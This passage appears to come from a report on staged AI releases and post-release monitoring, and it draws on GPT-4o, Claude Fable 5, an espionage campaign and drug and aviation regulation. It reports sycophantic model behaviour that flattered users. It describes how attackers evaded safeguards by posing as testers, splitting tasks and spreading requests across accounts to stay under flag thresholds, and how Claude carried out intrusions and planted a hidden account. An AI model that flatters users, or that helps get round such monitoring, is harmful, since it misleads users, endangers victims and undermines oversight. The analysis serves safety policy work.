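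Then there is the chance that the original safety argument was simply wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a developer that claims a failure rate of one in a billion and is 99% confident in the claim. If the claim is wrong, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. The worst-case average is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

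or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Lowering the claimed rate to one in a trillion would hardly change the result, whereas halving the doubt would halve it.

A developer should therefore choose a size for the first stage that allows for the possibility that the safety argument is wrong. Use without failures then slowly reduces the doubt. Someone who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 needs about 1,000 uses without a failure before the worst-case average failure rate falls to one in 10,000.

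### GPT-2 and the GPT-4o update

In an early example of staging by capability, OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in four versions of increasing size over nine months in 2019. The first, in February, was 8% the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the time between releases let OpenAI analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

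In August, OpenAI wrote that it expected to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the third version could change that plan. OpenAI could only have held back the full model, since people had already downloaded the earlier versions.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the different versions. OpenAI reported in November that the second version scored 6.07 out of 10, the third 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But this evidence came from a survey that included text from the full model. Public use of the smaller versions could not have provided it, because a larger model is a different system.

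*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI allowed far less time in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release a sycophantic model update. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions.

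OpenAI started rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, and that night OpenAI changed its system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday OpenAI began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

A larger trial of the update would probably not have helped, because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. One change in the update also trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI rolled back the update successfully, but people had used the faulty model for several days by then.

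OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch and comment on them. Volunteers can report that a model is too flattering, which OpenAI cannot learn from counting thumbs-up ratings.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic staged access to Claude Mythos Preview based on trust, opening it on 7 April 2026 to a group of large technology and cybersecurity firms (Nolan, 2026). According to *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026), the model was very good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

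About 50 organisations had access at first. According to an article republished by Westword, the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to add more. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations, after several weeks of work with the existing partners, open-source developers and the US government. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

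Those eight weeks gave defenders the intended head start and confirmed that the model would be valuable to an attacker. They were poor evidence about whether the safeguards would stop an attacker, because the partners were there to fix software and had little reason to try to bypass the safeguards.

The expansion was also large compared with the record. Fifty organisations had used the model for eight weeks, which is 400 organisation-weeks. If all 200 used it as heavily as the first 50, they would match that in two weeks. At that rate, under the n/3 rule, Anthropic would have had to check the results again in less than five days.

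OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra in several ways. On 3 September 2026 it started with organisations in the Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor reported that OpenAI initially limited access to businesses so that they could deal with vulnerabilities. OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get the model "over the coming days" (quoted in Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026).

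OpenAI announced the timetable for the next stage on the day the first one began, so it probably didn't expect the first stage to change its plans. A few days can be enough to catch crashes or a flood of wrongly refused requests, but that is very little time for businesses to find and repair flaws in their systems, or for a developer to learn how people might misuse a model with Critical hacking skills.

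### Attackers, slow harms and disasters

Attackers are rare, and a small first group of customers may not contain any. If one customer in 10,000 is an attacker, a random group of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including none. A vetted group should have none by design. Either way, the developer may see no serious attacks until it opens the model to everyone.

During a limited stage, a developer can invite people to attack the model, which can expose some weaknesses that ordinary use by a small group might never reveal. SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol's biological safeguards, for example, found such weaknesses.

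Slow harms are harder to catch. Suppose a chatbot makes some lonely users dependent on it, and the signs appear after twelve weeks. A developer that follows the n/3 rule with weekly stages will have increased total use about 32-fold by then, having seen no sign of the harm at earlier stages. To catch the harm early, the developer would have to follow a small first group for at least twelve weeks before giving anyone else access.

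Some disasters, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, are unacceptable even once, so a developer can't wait for one to find out whether its model makes them possible. It can count warning signs instead. Bishop and colleagues note that safety engineers would usually want to include potential accidents among the mishaps they count. An AI developer could count every dangerous answer that gets past its safeguards, even if the user does nothing with it.

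Suppose a staged rollout produces no answers that give dangerous help in a million uses. The rate of such answers is then probably below three in a million. If one such answer in 1,000 leads to a disaster, the rate of disasters is below three in a billion. But the "one in 1,000" has to come from other evidence, and for most AI disasters it would be little more than a guess. The estimate also depends on the first users including people who ask for dangerous help.

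### The case for learning from release

OpenAI calls its practice of releasing successive models and learning from their use *iterative deployment*. The main argument for it, which OpenAI makes in its account of the GPT-4o failure, is that tests can't anticipate every problem, and real use helps the company notice subtle ones and understand what matters to people. A year earlier, OpenAI had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A company that hadn't released its models might have kept testing for the wrong things.

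Gradual release also gives other people time to adjust. This was one of OpenAI's hopes when it staged the release of GPT-2, and Anthropic used the same reasoning when it gave Mythos to defenders first. A series of smaller steps may well be safer than releasing a much more powerful model later with no experience of real use.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, rejects the idea that a lack of accidents can justify more exposure. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), he argues that this approach puts other road users at undue risk. He applies the same criticism to phased releases of software updates and to arguments that start from the belief that a system is probably perfect, as the simplest version of Bishop and colleagues' method does.

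Bishop and colleagues can answer that their method limits the risk at every stage to a level somebody has judged acceptable. The disagreement is then partly about whether the prior confidence is justified, and partly about who accepts the risk. A pedestrian hasn't agreed to take part in a test of a car, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in a test of OpenAI's agents. Customers who try a new chatbot at least chose to use it, though most people who received the GPT-4o update didn't know about it because OpenAI hadn't announced it in advance.

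Koopman would instead tie each expansion to the safety case. Before adding users, the developer would need a better argument that the system is safe for them. A month without reported problems could be part of that argument but would not be enough by itself. This is slower, but it would force the developer to explain why a record with fifty trusted companies is evidence that the system is safe with millions of strangers.

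OpenAI says it tests extensively before launch for the severe dangers it knows about, and relies more on real use to find subtle or emerging problems. This division is sensible when failures are visible and the company can undo them quickly. But sycophancy is a weak example of a problem that only a release could reveal. OpenAI had already discussed the risk and written guidelines telling the model to avoid it, so testing for it before launch would have been much better than releasing a faulty model to everyone. The growth in requests for personal advice is a better example, because no test of the model could have shown how many people would start asking for it.

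## Monitoring and withdrawal after release

After release, a developer can watch how people use a model, look for failures its tests missed, and correct them. This can limit the harm if the decision to release was wrong, but it doesn't make that decision better justified. How much it helps depends on how soon the developer notices a problem and whether there is still time to act on it.

### How developers notice problems

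The fastest monitors are classifiers, which work during the conversation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, whose underlying model is very good at hacking. They block clearly dangerous requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws, which might come from a defender. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still gets nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this buffer a "safety margin", though it differs from the allowance for growing capability that Risk Reports depend on. The company made the buffer much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, knowing that customers would find the extra refusals frustrating.

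A classifier that judges single requests can miss an attack made up of many harmless-looking steps, so developers also investigate accounts. Suppose a classifier flags one ordinary request in 1,000 and one attack request in 50. At 100 million uses a day, it raises about 100,000 false alarms daily, too many for people to read. But an ordinary account that sends 1,000 requests gets one flag on average, while an attacker's account that sends as many gets 20. If staff investigate only accounts with ten or more flags, they catch over 99% of such attackers and mistakenly investigate about one ordinary account in nine million. Real accounts are harder to tell apart, because a security researcher's legitimate work will trigger the classifier repeatedly.

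Attackers can defeat this method by spreading their requests across many accounts. If they send the same 1,000 requests from 100 accounts, each account gets 0.2 flags on average and none is likely to reach ten. The developer then has to work out that the accounts belong to the same attackers.

Developers learn of other problems from people outside the company. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit *jailbreaks* (ways around a model's safeguards). It also announced a team to watch its main channels for such reports around the clock. In December 2025, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, told Congress that the company also had agreements with other leading developers to share signs of attacks (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

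Once a developer has confirmed a problem, it can patch the safeguards, ban accounts, remove a feature, or suspend the model while it looks for a fix. It can also withdraw a version permanently, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

### How much harm comes before the correction

Let h be the chance that a single use leads to harm, N the number of uses per day, D the days the developer takes to detect the problem and R the days it then takes to respond. The expected number of harmful events before the correction is

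h × N × (D + R)

With one harmful success per million uses, 100 million uses a day and ten days in total, this gives 10⁻⁶ × 10⁸ × 10 = 1,000 events. The table splits the ten days into eight for detection and two for response, then changes one or two terms at a time.

| What the developer improves | Harmful events before correction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 |
| Detects the problem in one day | 300 |
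| Responds in half a day | 850 |
| Both of these | 150 |
| Blocks 90% of harmful successes as they happen | 100 |

Monitoring that only raises an alarm reduces D. Here, even instant detection would leave 200 events, because the response would still take two days. A developer can shorten R by, for example, keeping the previous model ready to run and deciding in advance who may order the switch. Classifiers that block requests reduce h, and limits on access reduce N.

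But these terms affect one another. Suppose monitoring detects one harmful event in 100. On average, the developer notices the first one after 100 events, whatever the traffic. At full traffic that takes a day, and another 200 events happen during the two-day response. If the model gets only 1% of the traffic, there is one harmful event a day, so detection takes about 100 days and two more events happen during the response. The total falls from 300 to 102, about a threefold reduction, even though N falls a hundredfold. To get the total much lower, the developer also has to notice a larger share of the events.

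The formula assumes that harm happens at a steady rate, but a jailbreak can spread. If one person uses it successfully on the first day and the daily number of successful uses then doubles each day, there will be 1,023 successful uses in ten days, about as many as in the steady example. Stopping a day earlier would prevent about half of them, compared with a tenth at the steady rate.

If even one occurrence of a disaster would be unacceptable, monitoring helps only if it detects preparations for it, such as a user's repeated attempts to get help with a pathogen.

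### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group, which had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

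The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless and, as Graham testified, spread the work over many accounts. Claude did 80–90% of the work without step-by-step human direction.

Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. One of its automated systems prompted staff to investigate, and over the next ten days they banned accounts as they found them, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities. D was therefore at most 14 days and R about ten, although many of the accounts must have stopped working sooner.

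Anthropic detected the attack and responded too late to protect the first victims. In one example in Anthropic's report, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw and use it to break in. In another, it took two to six hours to copy a database of user accounts and sort the contents by their value to a spy. Anthropic would have had to detect the attack and respond on the same day to prevent the first thefts.

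The two-week figure also comes from a single attack that Anthropic caught. Nobody knows how many it missed, so we can't infer from this case how long detection usually takes. Anthropic believes it eventually noticed the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the group was sending several requests a second, and a more patient attacker might have stayed hidden for longer.

Anthropic improved its classifiers afterwards and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks early. By September 2026 it had many more groups to watch. Malpedia, an online library of malware research, lists 37 of Anthropic's labels for such groups alongside the misuse report the company published that month. Catching them shows that the monitoring works to some extent, but outsiders can't tell how well without knowing how many groups went undetected. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index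 Summer 2026* (2026), which reviews the leading developers' safety practices, recommends that Anthropic treat prevention as seriously as detection.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The longest withdrawal of a leading model in 2026 began with a government order, which followed a report from outside researchers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners |
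| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Customers can use Fable 5 again |

Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Department of Commerce ordered the suspension when the government learned of their report, according to McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the order didn't give specific details of the security concern. The order covered foreign nationals even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality as they used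 the model, so it cut off all of them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls to restrict access to AI models.

Anthropic then tested how much capability the jailbreak had exposed. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test.

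With help from the government and Amazon, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If the reported behaviour had been as harmful as the events in the earlier example, blocking 99% of cases would still have left one event a day. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and these go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, tried both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

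The case shows that a company can withdraw a model from all its customers almost at once, at least when the model runs only on servers the company controls. It is weaker evidence on whether the withdrawal was worthwhile. Customers lost 18 days of use before the order was lifted, and if Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension removed very little risk. The government may not have known that on 12 June, and a short pause can be sensible while someone finds out. But the tests could have taken much less time than the suspension did, since they only required giving a few other models the same tasks.

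Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be to justify such a step. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun to draft a common scale. The current proposal has four criteria:

1. how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how much work it takes to turn the result into an attack;
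4. how easily other people can find or learn the technique.

Amazon's technique would score very low on the first, if Anthropic's tests are right. The last two affect how fast harm would grow in the days before a fix. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

Anthropic had prepared for this kind of problem. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards, and at launch it warned that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible. Its stated aim is to find serious jailbreaks, with its partners, before criminals do. After the suspension, it promised designated government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that they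 could test both before a broad release. Some of the checking that happened in public in June would then happen earlier.

### When nothing can be corrected

All these responses require the developer to control the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and run a copy on their own computers. The developer can publish a safer version later, but it can't make people switch, and the classifiers on its own servers don't screen the use of downloaded copies. Users can also train the refusals out of their copies. In the formula, R has no upper limit, and the developer doesn't know N or h.

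A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore can't rely on monitoring and withdrawal to argue that the model is safe. Before release, it needs enough evidence to cover everything people may do with the model for as long as copies exist, including with better tools that others build around it. The developer may learn more by first offering the model through its own servers for a few months, but that evidence comes from a model with working safeguards, which users of the published version can remove.

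Theft has the same effect, but without anyone having decided to accept the risk, and a thief is more likely than an ordinary user to intend harm. The danger of theft led METR to call training less reversible than release.

Graham testified that Anthropic could detect the attackers in the espionage campaign because they had to use its systems. He was arguing for limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic might benefit commercially from those limits. But the same reasoning applies to anyone who can run a capable model privately, because the developer's monitoring doesn't cover that use.

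Even full control of the model doesn't undo harm already done. Anthropic's bans stopped the spies from using those accounts, but not from keeping the data they had taken. In one attack, Claude created a permanent hidden account on the victim's system, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed continuing access to other teams. The victims had to close those routes themselves, so notifying them quickly mattered as much as banning the accounts quickly.

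### Drugs that regulators keep studying

Medicine has for decades combined strict testing before approval with further study afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally required at least two good clinical trials before a company may sell a new drug, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that the FDA also required at least one study after approval for 97 of the 110 new drugs it approved between 2009 and 2012.

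Downing, Shah and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to the abstract of their 2017 paper, reproduced in PCOM Library's *Hot Topics*, they counted three kinds of later safety event: withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and FDA safety announcements. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs, or 32%, had at least one such event. The median time to the first was 4.2 years.

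Nearly a third of the 222 drugs turned out to have a problem serious enough for a public warning, even though they had passed a demanding review. Only three were withdrawn for safety reasons. The review missed many hazards, but the later evidence mostly changed how doctors used the drugs.

*Accelerated approval* lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on less evidence, after an early sign that it works, such as shrinking tumours. The company must confirm the benefit later. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs given this approval between 2011 and 2020. By the end of the study, 33 had moved to full approval, 11 had left the market and eight still had accelerated approval. Only two of the 11 withdrawals were for safety reasons.

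The FDA took some safety action on 36 of the 52 drugs, or 69%, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 32% for new drugs in general, because the cancer study also counts ordinary additions to a label's list of warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out. Boxed warnings, announcements and safety withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%. Even this narrower comparison can't show whether less evidence at approval leads to more harm, because the two groups of drugs treat different diseases and the studies cover different periods. Other research, cited in *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, does associate faster approvals with more safety events later.

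As in aviation and nuclear power, later studies of a drug add to a case that had to be adequate before release. When the FDA approves a drug, it usually also decides what the company still has to find out. An AI developer could similarly list, on release day, the questions its evidence leaves open, set a date for answering each one, and commit to restricting the model if an answer is bad or late.

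### The risk estimate between two crashes

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The crash was linked to a flaw in the plane's flight-control software. On 7 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the US, ordered airlines to follow new instructions for such a failure, FlightGlobal reported. The FAA then estimated that leaving the flaw in place would lead to at least 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019).

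The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. Its administrator later defended this by saying the agency had believed the emergency order was enough, Aerospace America reported. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

The FAA's estimate of fifteen crashes over the 737 MAX fleet's lifetime meant about one every two or three years, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. At that rate, the chance of another crash in the three months or so between the estimate and the second crash was roughly 8–12%. It should have been even lower, because most of the 4,800 aircraft had not been built yet. A crash that soon is a reason to suspect that the true risk was higher, though it doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

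AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA assumed 99 out of 100 crews would follow the instructions and react correctly within ten seconds, amid a confusion of alarms. If crashes are proportional to the share of crews who fail, assuming that only 90 out of 100 would cope raises the forecast from 15 to 150. The instructions were the safeguard until a permanent fix was ready, but the FAA had little evidence of how well they would work in a real emergency.

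An AI company that keeps a faulty model in service behind a new classifier makes the same kind of bet as the FAA. Under the decision rule for releases, keeping the model available is justified if the benefit exceeds the harm expected before the fix arrives, but that harm estimate can change tenfold with the classifier's assumed success rate. The FAA had a real accident to study and still made a decision that looks wrong in hindsight.

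Outsiders couldn't challenge the assumption at the time because the FAA did the analysis privately. A congressional committee released the analysis in December 2019, nine months after the second crash. A panel of the National Academies of Sciences later reviewed the FAA's method and made 13 recommendations, but the agency declined to discuss this estimate with the panel.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

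The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examines what lessons the FDA offers for overseeing *foundation models*, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. It compares these models with both drugs and medical devices, and discusses the limits of the FDA's approach as well as its strengths. It argues that an assessor of an AI system must consider the model and its data, as well as where people will use the system, how competent they are and whether they can avoid it.

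This approach suits an AI product with a single purpose fairly well. If a company sells a chatbot that helps hospital doctors choose the dose of one drug, a regulator can identify who will use it, test it on typical cases and require the company to report mistakes. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the industry, agrees that the FDA's methods carry over most directly to products of this kind.

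The underlying model is harder to assess before release because people can use it for almost anything. Before approving a drug, the FDA knows which disease it is for and roughly who will take it. The AI Now Institute doubts that anyone can list a foundation model's possible harms in advance and test for them. It suggests that financial regulators, who deal with risks to the whole banking system, may offer a better example for these models. In a longer report from August 2024, the institute draws lessons from the FDA about regulating a changing market before products go on sale, but does not treat the agency as a road map for AI.

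Another difficulty is that AI models are replaced much faster than drugs. A drug stays the same substance for as long as a company sells it, so ten years of records are about one product. When a new drug showed a serious safety problem, the first one typically appeared after 4.2 years. Anthropic would release about 25 models in that time at its present pace. Some drug hazards take much longer to appear. An older study cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* found that half of all new boxed warnings came more than seven years after a drug's introduction. A model with a similarly slow effect on its users would be obsolete before anyone noticed, and its successors might share the fault.

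AI systems also have attackers, who can make a rare failure more common by explaining online how to cause it. A drug side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 doesn't become more common that way. And a drug mostly harms the person who takes it, who can ask a doctor about the risks, whereas the victims of the espionage campaign weren't using Claude.

In some respects, AI developers can monitor and correct their products more easily than drug companies can. A doctor may never connect a patient's heart attack with a pill, or may not report it, while a developer that runs a model on its own servers can examine conversations, within the limits of its privacy rules. It can also change every customer's version in hours. But the harm often happens outside the conversation, where the developer can't see it. If a model gives a subtly wrong answer about a medicine, the developer's records may show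 only that the user seemed satisfied.
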